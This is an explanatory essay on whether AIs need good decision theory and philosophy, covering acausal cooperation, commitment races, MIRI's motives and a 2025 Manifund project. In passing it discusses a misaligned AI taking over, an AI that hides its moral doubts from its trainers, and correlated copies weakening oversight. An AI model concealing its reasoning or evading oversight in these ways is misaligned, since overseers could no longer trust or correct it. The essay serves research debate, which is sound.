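An AI could make such a mistake before it became any good at philosophy. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, Dai discusses designs that would use the minds of human philosophers to solve an AI's philosophical problems, even if the designers didn't understand how philosophy works. An AI built this way seems to need superhuman power before it can solve those problems, so its makers couldn't test it safely, and it might cause a disaster in the meantime. Dai would prefer to understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm, but sees no clear hints about how to begin.

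Dai still has this worry. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, which researches how the arrival of advanced AI might go, he discussed whether AIs' wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, maths and science. He also argues that a pause in AI development would buy time to work on AIs' philosophical competence.

Philosophy might lag behind the sciences because it provides so little feedback, as with the correlations discussed earlier that nobody can check. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy differs from the sciences no more than the sciences differ from one another, which gives some hope that AI will speed up both. Even then, if progress were very fast, a small difference in pace could leave philosophy far behind.

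### Trusting an answer nobody can check

Yudkowsky objected to this kind of plan in 2012. He argued that philosophical questions are hard because we don't know which steps lead to the right answer, as we do when we give a computer a long calculation, and that if we did know, we could probably carry out the steps ourselves with little computing power. He gave the example of someone who claims to have written a program that will solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of processor time, where it is hard to see why anyone should believe the output.

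Dai couldn't see how people would solve enough philosophical problems before somebody built a powerful AI unless one procedure could solve them all, so he asked Yudkowsky whether such a procedure might exist. Yudkowsky thought this very unlikely, but he pointed out that problems tend to look more complicated than their solutions, and that a single procedure had turned out to work for all empirical questions.

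Language models have weakened part of Yudkowsky's objection. They have learned from human writing to assess philosophical arguments moderately well, without anyone writing down the steps. A developer can therefore build a system that does philosophy without first understanding how philosophy works. But she still can't tell whether its answer to an unfamiliar question is right, which was the more important part of the objection.

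The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, proposes a way around this. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so they could grade AIs until the AIs were somewhat better than most human philosophers. Those AIs could then grade the next generation, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that we could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

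This works only while judging an answer remains easier than producing one, which isn't always so. Confirming that a chess move is the best one available is about as hard as finding it, because a player has to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. Philosophical arguments may be similar, because a good argument has to survive objections, and the defence against each objection has to survive further objections. A grader who can follow only the first few exchanges might reward the wrong side, and the next generation of graders would then learn to make the same mistake.

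### When later would be too late

Nguyen and Aldred describe three situations in which developers could now, but not later, affect whether AIs practise ECL. In one, a misaligned AI takes over and nobody can influence it any more. In another, the AI does what its operators intend, but they don't want it to consider ECL. In the last, the AI has good values but makes a grave error when it first thinks seriously about ECL, because its training never prepared it for such ideas.

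They also suggest that an AI may need to commit to ECL early, since its acausal influence might shrink over time. They argue that working on future AIs is itself a form of cooperation, rather than just a way of postponing it. If a civilisation makes a real effort, that is evidence that others like it are doing the same, and all of them gain from those that succeed. If it makes only a half-hearted effort, that is evidence that the others are half-hearted too.

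The argument for acting early is strongest if views on decision theory don't converge. If every capable reasoner would reach the same view of ECL whatever people did this decade, most of the early work on AIs' decision theory would be wasted. A misaligned AI would reach that view without our help, people who had forbidden the inquiry would change their minds, and an aligned AI would recover from its early errors.

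However, convergence would have to happen soon enough. If a misaligned AI killed everyone in its first month, accepting ECL in its second year would be too late to save them. Even if AIs' views wouldn't converge, early work is worthwhile only if developers can influence where an AI's views end up and know which direction would be an improvement. Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that such work might also reduce the chance of successful alignment.

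The four policies suit different situations. Deference is useless once a misaligned AI has taken over, because it won't ask anyone. A view that its developers had taught it might survive, but Nguyen isn't sure that making such an AI wiser would be good. If the operators forbid the inquiry, an AI that is brilliant at philosophy may never get to use that ability, and persuading the operators would be more useful. Better reasoning helps most where an aligned AI might make a mistake, which is usually the case people have in mind when they hope to leave decision theory until later.

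### Learning too much too soon

An AI could reason flawlessly and still damage its prospects by learning certain facts before making certain agreements. Nguyen gives the example of risk-pooling, in which two people who might each lose all their money agree beforehand that if only one does, the other will share.

Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 each, and exactly one of them is about to lose it all, with equal chances. Both value money at its square root, so $100 is worth 10 to them and $50 about 7.1. Without an agreement, each has an even chance of 10 or nothing, which averages 5. If they agree to share what is left, each is certain to get $50, worth about 7.1. Once both know who will lose, they can no longer reach this deal, because the lucky one would drop from 10 to about 7.1 by agreeing to it.

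Alice might instead find out by herself before she answers Bob's offer to share. She then accepts only if she is going to lose.

| | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5 | 5 |
| They agree before either knows | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Alice looks first and Bob doesn't know | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Alice looks first and Bob knows | 5 | 5 |

If Alice looks in secret, she gains and Bob loses. But if Bob knows she has looked, he knows she would accept only when the deal was bad for him, so he withdraws the offer. Both then do worse than if she had not looked.

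When Alice and Bob are people, Bob often can't tell whether Alice has looked, so extra information seldom hurts her. Nguyen thinks looking in secret would be very hard in acausal cooperation. This is plausible because a distant agent that predicts how Alice reasons may also predict that she would look. And if the agent reasons as she does, her looking is evidence that it looks too.

Another problem for an EDT agent is that it loses influence over anything it already knows. Once it is certain what the other agent has chosen, P(C|C) and P(C|D) are equal.

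Partial knowledge of what the other agent will do also shrinks influence, so even evidence that the other will cooperate can remove most of an agent's reason to cooperate. In the earlier example of agents who are 80% likely to match, influence was 0.6 and the benefit had to be about 1.7 times the cost. Suppose one then finds evidence that is nine times as likely if the other cooperates as if it defects. It now thinks the other is 97% likely to cooperate if it does so itself, and 69% likely if it doesn't. Its influence falls to 0.28, and the benefit must be at least 3.6 times the cost. If the evidence is 99 times as likely, influence is below 0.04 and the benefit must be more than 27 times the cost.

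An updateless agent would avoid this by sticking to the policy that looked best before it found the evidence. But an AI has to do some philosophy to discover that it should be updateless, and in the process it could learn things it should have stayed ignorant of. If it hurries, it may lock in a foolish commitment, as in the commitment races described earlier.

This affects what developers should let early AIs find out. The harmful facts are mostly specific ones, such as which distant agents exist, what they have chosen, and how strong the AI's position is compared with theirs. General arguments about whether CDT is correct seem much safer. A developer might therefore let early systems work on Newcomb's problem but not let them simulate particular civilisations. The distinction isn't sharp, because an AI that worked out which decision theory most civilisations adopt would have learned something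 about what they do. But an AI that avoided the subject altogether couldn't prepare for threats from distant agents.

Nguyen doubts that people with access to a superhuman AI would have the foresight to avoid harmful information by default. Nguyen and the Center on Long-Term Risk have therefore worked separately on AIs' "metacognition", which here includes judging what is better not to learn yet.

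### Which questions can't wait

DiGiovanni has tried to identify the questions on which an aligned AI would need sound attitudes before doing anything irreversible. He calls them "wisdom concepts". An AI's views on these questions help determine what would count as a catastrophic mistake, but no test clearly shows which views are correct.

He imagines two copies of an aligned AI that has mastered everything it can check. As they discuss acausal trade, one estimates a 0.213 probability that certain distant superintelligences make decisions the way it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind this estimate. The first answers that the principles have worked well in the past, but that was on questions with checkable answers. They consider falling back on an idealised version of what their developers believed in 2030, but one of them asks what "idealised" means.

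Decision theory is one of DiGiovanni's wisdom concepts. Another is anthropics, which concerns what an agent should infer from the fact that it exists and has the observations it has. Which values an agent should help under ECL depends heavily on anthropics. He also includes what makes a belief rational, what sorts of things are real, how to allow for possibilities one has never thought of, how an agent with limited computing power should reason, and what to do when unsure about any of these.

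An AI could go wrong on these questions while trying to be careful. DiGiovanni describes an AI that commits to doing whatever a wiser version of itself would originally have wanted. It defines "wiser" by its current principles for setting prior probabilities. Later it concludes that thinking in terms of priors was a mistake, but its commitment still binds it to those principles.

He worries that the first AIs to which people hand over these questions will influence the views of all later ones, so those AIs need good attitudes from the start. He doesn't think people must answer all the questions before then. Keeping the questions for humans wouldn't necessarily be safer, because competition might decide which humans had a say and might favour views for reasons other than their merit.

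Others think that building AI locks in very few philosophical answers. An alignment researcher who debated this with Dai tentatively expected philosophical errors to do only modest harm over the next "subjective century", meaning a hundred years' worth of thinking, however quickly it happens. He could not find any early choices that seemed critical, and guessed that the ones he had considered might together make a 5% difference over a few hundred subjective years. Decisions about settling space seemed to him far off in subjective time. Dai replied that humanity might already have done itself great harm through a philosophical mistake, by building huge nuclear arsenals without adequate safeguards.

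The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, also argues that we don't need to solve such questions now, or even know how we would solve them. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong and manage anyway. In his view, it is enough to handle the immediate stages competently, even if nobody can yet map out the rest of the route. He would first build AIs that don't go rogue, then use them to work out how to handle the harder philosophy.

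Carlsmith makes exceptions, though. Almost any advanced AI that people work with will be able to manipulate them, so it needs a good understanding of manipulation from the start. He also thinks an AI with the wrong approach to decision theory could plausibly cause a catastrophe in a conflict or negotiation. His position is therefore closer to DiGiovanni's than it first appears, since both want early AIs to have sound attitudes on a few questions and to leave the rest open.

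Counting in subjective time makes waiting look safer than it is. If AIs think a thousand times as fast as people, they can do a century of thinking in about five weeks. They would have plenty of time for philosophy before anyone settled another star system, but they could also learn a century's worth of facts about distant agents in those five weeks. So although slow physical expansion protects against hasty decisions about space, it doesn't keep AIs from learning too much about those agents.

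### Deferring to people

A deferential AI would leave the contested decisions to humans, but it would still have to act in the meantime. An AI that ignores distant agents until people make up their minds is doing what CDT recommends. Waiting does little harm if the AI can start cooperating later, but more if its influence is shrinking or an opportunity won't return.

Dai worries about a period when events move too quickly for people to follow. An AI might have to decide which alliances to join, how to respond to threats and whether to modify itself, when its user has no considered view on the philosophy involved. The AI may also be unable to predict what the user would think after years of reflection. Carlsmith adds, in discussing manipulation, that the AI may foresee that people will give opposite answers depending on how it presents the problem.

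People might also give the AI bad instructions. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai points out that an AI that accepts human correction would often have to accept it from people who are wrong about very important matters. Someone who debated the subject with him raised the related problem that the public could press developers to replace an AI's right answers with wrong ones.

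Dai's larger argument is that training an AI to be aligned may make it worse at philosophy. Nobody has settled what values are or whether there are objective moral truths, so a competent philosopher should be unsure whether serving humans is right. Training that demands certainty on this point could suppress the reasoning that leads to doubt. The AI might come to deny that there are moral truths because that view is the easiest to reconcile with obedience, or it might keep its doubts and hide them. Training for obedience could also distort its reasoning about decision theory. It could push the AI to reject an argument for using resources to promote distant agents' values, whatever the argument's merits, because its users may not want resources used that way.

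One reader suggested dividing the work among systems that do philosophical research without applying it to themselves, systems that use the results on behalf of people, and simple tools that just follow instructions. This might reduce the conflict that Dai describes, since the research systems would have no position of their own to defend. It wouldn't prevent the harm of learning dangerous facts too early if the research systems included those facts in their reports. The systems that acted on the reports would also have to be good enough at philosophy to judge when to trust them.

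### Is "better reasoning" a neutral aim?

Supporters of every decision theory could accept some of the training that teaches an AI to reason better. Graders from any camp can agree on whether an AI has correctly worked out what CDT recommends, found an invalid step or stated an opponent's case fairly. Bentham's Bulldog wants graders to go further and assess the general quality of an AI's reasoning, whether or not they agree with its conclusions.

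Grading reasoning separately from its conclusion is much harder when the graders disagree about what good reasoning is. A grader who accepts CDT may think the EDT argument for cooperating with a twin makes an elementary mistake, confusing causing something with learning about it. A grader who accepts EDT may say the CDT argument for defecting ignores the best evidence. Both can sincerely believe they are grading the reasoning and not the conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog admits that more skill might not bring agreement, since an ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian.

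Carl Shulman has suggested a way to choose between standards of reasoning. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason differently, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which one did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask that one the philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan.

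Checking an AI's forecasts could expose one that reasons badly in general, but it is unlikely to show whether CDT or EDT is better. An agent of either kind can forecast very well, because the theories disagree about which probabilities should guide a choice, not about what will happen. Developers could instead score the agents by their winnings, but defenders of CDT reject that test in Newcomb's problem, so using it would assume the answer in advance.

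Carlsmith doesn't claim that his standard is neutral. He calls the philosophy he wants "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct way to do some of it, particularly ethics. Teaching it to an AI may then be less like teaching maths and more like bringing someone up in a culture. He expects superintelligences to be capable of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and thinks the main difficulty will be getting them to do that kind. Dai answers that humans disagree so much that much of their philosophy must be wrong. He says developers currently seem to have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, reproduce the full range of human disagreement in their AIs, or find some compromise, and he finds none of these attractive.

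Making a model more competent may also shift its opinions toward EDT, since models that know more decision theory tend to favor it. This could reflect either EDT's merits or the leanings of the texts and people that models learn from. To test whether graders pass on their leanings, a developer could have supporters of CDT grade the reasoning of one copy of a model and supporters of EDT grade another's, telling both groups to ignore the conclusions. If the copies came to share their graders' views, she would have been teaching them a theory along with reasoning skills, and would need to choose graders as carefully as she would choose a theory.

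## Why do researchers and funders rank this work so differently?

In its early years, the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put decision theory near the top of its list of problems. In 2025, Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen sought funding to influence AIs' decision theory and knew of nobody else working on the problem even close to full-time. Supporters of the early work gave different reasons for it, and those reasons lead to different views on whether it is worth doing now.

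### Why MIRI worked on decision theory

Wei Dai describes the institute's worry as practical. If people built a superintelligence before fully solving decision theory, it might give in to an acausal threat, lose a commitment race or be unable to cooperate with other AIs.

Dai also thinks decision theory ranked first partly because Yudkowsky regarded metaethics (which asks what moral claims mean and whether any are true) as solved and thought the question of an AI's values could wait. That left decision theory as the most important open philosophical problem for AI safety. Dai disagreed to some extent, but admits he may not have argued hard enough, because this ranking gave new importance to ideas he already had.

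According to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, it was once common knowledge on LessWrong that the institute meant to build a safe superintelligence itself. That plan made the question more pressing, because the institute would have to decide what rule the AI's code should follow.

MIRI's later research agenda gave decision theory a similar place. Soares and Fallenstein list it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* as one of four topics in the design of reliable agents. Another is logical uncertainty, or what to believe about mathematical facts one hasn't yet worked out. They treat specifying an AI's values as a separate problem.

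In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger gives a different account from MIRI's side. He says MIRI worked on decision theory because puzzles about copies, predictors and coordination showed that people didn't understand what good reasoning is. MIRI wasn't trying to make sure that AIs followed a decision theory. He has also written that the main reason was never a fear that someone would mistakenly build CDT into an AI. He compares the work to learning about gravity before building a rocket. Understanding gravity doesn't tell engineers how to build the rocket, but without it they would have to rely on trial and error, which is a bad method when they can't undo their mistakes.

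Nate Soares, who led much of this research, describes the problem using a function *f* that takes an AI's next action and returns a number for how good the universe is if the AI takes that action. The AI has to find the action that makes *f* largest, but somebody first has to settle what "if the AI takes that action" means. An AI could maximise *f* perfectly and still do badly because it had the wrong *f*. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma against a twin, defecting gives the larger *f* if the twin's choice stays fixed, and cooperating gives the larger *f* if the twin's choice changes with the agent's.

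Even the newer theories leave this "if" unclear. In an example from the discussion of Bensinger's comment, an agent made of computer code has to turn left or right, and becomes certain that its code will turn left. When it then considers what would happen if it turned right, the only cases left are ones in which its hardware has failed, so it may reject turning right even if the shop it wants is on that side.

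The same discussion included a coordination problem. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma each suspect that the other will cooperate 1% of the time if they do the same, and never otherwise. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who goes along with the suspected strategy averages 1.01, and one who doesn't gets at most 1, so both go along with it even though they could have had 2 each. Superintelligences that predicted each other accurately might still settle on a poor outcome like this, so the problem matters for acausal dominance too.

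The two accounts of MIRI's motives overlap. Yudkowsky added to Bensinger's explanation that an AI may not acquire the decision theory we want just by improving itself, which is close to the worry Dai describes. In his 2018 exchange with Cohen, Yudkowsky also argued for studying logical decision theories before building even a limited CDT agent, because he thinks programmers should understand a theory one step more sophisticated than the program they write. He would trust someone who understood the sorting algorithm quicksort but chose the simpler mergesort because it was easier to debug. He would be less happy with someone who chose mergesort because they thought it was the best method they could understand.

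Different reasons for doing this work set different standards for success. Research meant to keep an AI from losing commitment races succeeds only if it changes what some AI does, while research aimed at understanding could succeed even if no developer deliberately gives an AI a decision theory.

A machine-learning researcher who sympathised with Bensinger's account still chose other work. The researcher expected the first powerful AIs to be quite unlike the ideal reasoners that MIRI studied, and thought that people could align them directly and then get their help with the theory. If nobody could build powerful AI without the theory, neglecting it would do little harm, because there would be no dangerous AI. The researcher worried instead that powerful AI would arrive without the theory and cause a catastrophe. Another participant replied that CDT, game theory and probability theory had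 helped people build AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, so a successful theory of agents might eventually be just as useful.

Developers have since built very capable AIs without the theory MIRI was looking for, which supports the first part of this argument. The second part is still open, and the same researcher found it plausible that people would need such a theory to align AIs much more powerful than themselves.

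### The case for making AIs less inclined to CDT

Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen's Manifund proposal is closer to the worry Dai describes than to Bensinger's account. They wanted to make AIs respond well to requests that involve decision theory, and to reduce any leaning towards CDT that training had produced by accident.

People who rank this work highly claim that a great deal is at stake. They argue that an aligned AI could lose all of humanity's resources if it handles its dealings with distant agents badly, and could multiply the value humanity creates if it handles them well. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) might be so easy to exploit that other agents would in effect control it, and it would no longer be aligned in practice. Even a misaligned AI could benefit distant civilisations that share some of our values if it is cooperative, or harm them if it is not.

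The claim about losing everything depends on who exploits the agent. A strict CDT agent mostly ignores threats from distant agents, so it would be in more danger from a better bargainer that it met directly.

The proposal also gives a reason for urgency that applies even if AIs never rewrite their own code. Most people know little about decision theory, and asking a language model is much easier than finding an expert. If early models favour CDT, they may persuade people of it, who may then build later models to favour it too. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen suggest that multi-agent training, traditional game theory and CDT's standing among academic philosophers could each lead models to favour CDT.

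They planned to write system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), guidance for the people who rate models' answers, and training examples of good reasoning about decision theory. AI companies would have to agree to use the prompts and guidance, but the examples might get into training data without the companies' help.

The team also planned experiments on whether a model's opinions and choices change together. In one, they would change a model's stated opinions about decision theory and see whether its choices changed. In another, they would train a model in games against itself and see whether its opinions changed, much as the Kimi researchers later did.

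Proponents of this work didn't intend to say much about it in public because the subject is so esoteric, but some of what they want has ordinary uses. A model that advises millions of people could check whether its advice would turn out worse than an alternative if every copy gave it. For example, if every copy sends drivers down the same quiet street to avoid a traffic jam, that street will fill with traffic too.

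### From decision theory to conceptual reasoning

Manifund approved the proposal around the middle of 2025. The money was mainly for Cooper's salary, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was to house the part of the project it funded. In a progress update about six months later, Nguyen reported that the team had instead chosen to start by measuring and improving how well language models reason about questions such as those in philosophy.

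The change was meant to support the team's plans, many of which involve AI assistants helping with research on distant agents. Most of that research consists of weighing arguments. Nguyen also expected better reasoning about arguments to help other work on AI safety. The team's next goal was a model that could write good critiques of an argument, and Nguyen thought the team was close to having one that could write high-quality LessWrong comments.

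In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) present the work as a way to advance a beneficial skill faster than others. They call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the right answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Their dataset then had 951 rated critiques.

One of the arguments in it is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The raters gave this critique almost no credit, because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the moral claim comes in with the second. But Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic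 model from 2025, gave the critique 0.9 out of 1 for strength.

Cooper and colleagues found that models' scores rose with their general capabilities. Ordinary progress might therefore produce much of the improvement anyway, which makes it less clear how much the team adds. But the same models didn't typically do better when they reasoned at length before answering. Extra reasoning is one of the main ways companies have improved models at maths and coding, so this skill may need deliberate attention.

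Nguyen posted a final report on the Manifund grant around May 2026, and the research has continued elsewhere. Anthropic has published the team's index of conceptual reasoning on its Alignment Science blog. Oesterheld works at Redwood on models' conceptual reasoning, much of it in collaboration with Anthropic, according to *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for applicants to the MATS research training programme.

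The team chose the new project partly to get help with the old one, so the change doesn't show that it now thinks decision theory is unimportant. The change may better reflect what AI companies want. Companies can use a model that judges arguments well whatever they think about distant civilisations, and Nguyen reported that the dataset had already attracted much interest from Anthropic.

### An exotic failure beside a takeover

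Dai's account of the institute's motives surprised the person who had asked. Acausal threats and commitment races seemed to them "an exotic failure mode" and a much lower priority than preventing an AI takeover. An AI able to modify itself might also fix its decision theory before anyone extorted it.

The second point depends on the earlier question of whether decision theories converge, but the first holds either way. A takeover by AIs that companies are already building could affect people now alive, whereas we would lose out on trade with distant agents only if a long series of assumptions held. Someone could accept every argument for ECL and still want nearly everyone to work on preventing a takeover until that danger has passed.

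Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen would answer that the danger may not pass. They think that if an AI does take over, its decision theory will still affect how much good or harm it does elsewhere. Their work is partly insurance against the failure that the questioner wants to prevent, so its value depends on how likely that failure is and how much anyone could salvage afterwards. One supporter of work on AIs that escape human control wrote that such work might be almost as important as keeping control, or more important. Their best guess was that it mattered less, but they said this guess had been "historically very unstable".

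Some people rank the work low because they reject one of its premises. DiGiovanni doubts that our choices tell us much about agents whose values differ from ours, and Critch expects that acausal considerations will mainly support ordinary decency. Others accept that an AI's treatment of distant agents matters but don't think developers need to act on it yet.

### Is it enough to predict what AIs will do?

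Another group thinks decision theory is useful but sees no need for a better one. In the discussion that followed Dai's account, one participant argued that predicting how AIs will behave only requires describing the decision theories they might follow. People can work out that CDT agents will rewrite themselves to cooperate with later copies, for example, without inventing a theory that also works in extreme cases.

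A second participant replied that intelligent people still disagree about these supposedly basic points, and that arguments about AI often turn out to depend on them. The participant said that economists who assume CDT make bad predictions about what many copies of one AI would do. The participant compared the situation to the time before anyone had invented probability theory, and added that mathematicians study extreme cases because they are often easier than ordinary ones.

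Yet the second participant wasn't planning to work on decision theory either, because they thought more work was unlikely to bring a quick breakthrough. They thought a substantial effort would have been worthwhile fifteen years earlier, in case the problem turned out to be fairly simple, but so far it hasn't. Another researcher has found decision theory more tractable than questions such as how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or bad experience. A decision theory has to solve many puzzles at once, which makes progress easier to recognize. But that researcher conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years could count against this view.

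The choice between theories may also matter little in practice. Philosophers who defend CDT usually mean it as a standard for what makes a choice rational, and needn't want anyone to build an AI that calculates the effects of each option and picks the best. If an AI that follows some other procedure would have better effects, CDT itself recommends building that AI. Someone who debated this with Bensinger therefore doubted that it mattered much whether CDT or an updateless theory was correct, since both seemed to recommend building AIs that take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

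Bensinger answered that the AI recommended by CDT would still behave oddly. He imagines a group of voters who do best if they all coordinate. One of them switches to Son-of-CDT at age 20. She takes into account how she and the others came to think alike during the following summer, but ignores the similarities that come from growing up together, because those existed before she switched.

The choice between decision theories may not matter much for AIs that deal only with agents they meet, since developers can build an AI before most of those meetings. It matters much more for dealings with distant agents, because a developer who accepts causal decision theory sees no reason to make an AI cooperate with them. How much the choice matters therefore depends partly on how seriously someone takes acausal dominance.

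### Could the work do harm?

A misaligned AI that bargains better will get more of what it wants, sometimes at our expense. Suppose the CDT agent in Yudkowsky's ultimatum game is a misaligned AI and its stubborn opponent shares our values. The AI settles for one cent, so our side gets $9.99 of the $10. If a developer had taught the AI to hold out successfully for an even split, our side would get only $5.

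Even a deal that benefits both parties can be bad for us. In the earlier two-region example, cooperation triples the totals of both X and Z, which is good for us only because we don't care about Z. Cooperation would make no difference if each unit of Z were as bad for us as a unit of X is good, and it would do harm if Z were any worse.

Finnveden calls the question of how to influence misaligned AIs "very gnarly" and finds it hard to tell which changes would be good overall. He is also inclined to postpone most questions about what humanity should eventually do, and mainly wants to know whether anything needs doing urgently. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen are more optimistic. They expect a misaligned AI that treats other agents better to do a lot of good, because some of those agents will partly share our values.

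Research on decision theory could also help people build dangerous AI. One researcher mostly stopped working on it because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. Another person suspected that AI might need insights about how agents reason about themselves before it became truly dangerous. If so, the Singularity Institute's support for decision theory could have made it one of the most dangerous institutions in existence. This fear now looks less pressing because AI companies have made rapid progress by other means. Better bargaining could still make a misaligned AI more effective, though.

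Developers may also want some AIs to follow causal decision theory (CDT) because correlated copies can weaken oversight. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen think this could be compatible with their plans if developers limited CDT to particular systems.

Finally, people who work on decision theory could have worked on alignment instead. So few people are involved that alignment loses little, although the loss might matter if they were unusually good at both. Finnveden suggests that ECL should lead people to choose their work a little less by their own values and a little more by their comparative advantage. He is discussing people who mainly want a flourishing future and people who mainly want to prevent suffering, but the same advice could lead a philosopher who is poor at machine learning to study decision theory even if they think alignment matters more.

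### Who paid for it

The Manifund project raised $80,050 from two donations of $30,000, two of $10,000 and one of $50. Thomas Larsen, one of the first donors, had a budget to give away through the site. He thought the team included some of the world's clearest thinkers on acausal interactions, and everyone he had asked about the team was positive.

Larsen's main doubts were that the team might well make no progress, and that any progress might not be good overall. He thought acausal interactions were very difficult to think about. He still wanted some people to work on the subject, and he trusted this team to consider the risks. About six months later, he gave the project the rest of his budget after seeing that fewer people had donated than he expected.

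He also noted that Good Ventures, a foundation that supplies much of the money for AI safety research, doesn't fund this kind of work. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which advises Good Ventures, could still recommend the work to other donors, but in practice that leaves much less money available.

A reviewer had earlier considered how much Open Philanthropy should support MIRI's wider research on reliable agents. The reviewer thought well of MIRI's staff but gave the research only about a 25% chance of being applicable, and thought other approaches were about 75% likely to be more promising. The reviewer was judging MIRI's attempt to find a complete theory of reasoning, and much of that judgement wouldn't apply to a project that tests how language models respond to training.

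The small sum raised on Manifund is weak evidence about the value of the work. The team was applying for money elsewhere and had deliberately set a low minimum. Oesterheld and Nguyen had other jobs, so the total doesn't include most of what the research cost. Donors might also have declined for reasons unrelated to the work's value, such as feeling unable to judge it or not wanting to explain it to others.

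The lack of money suggests that another donation would have more effect here than in a crowded field, because the best opportunities are probably still open. Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, cited the neglect of speculative and philosophical work as a reason to support it. But neglect increases the effect of a donation whether that effect is good or bad, so it can't settle Larsen's doubt about whether success would help.
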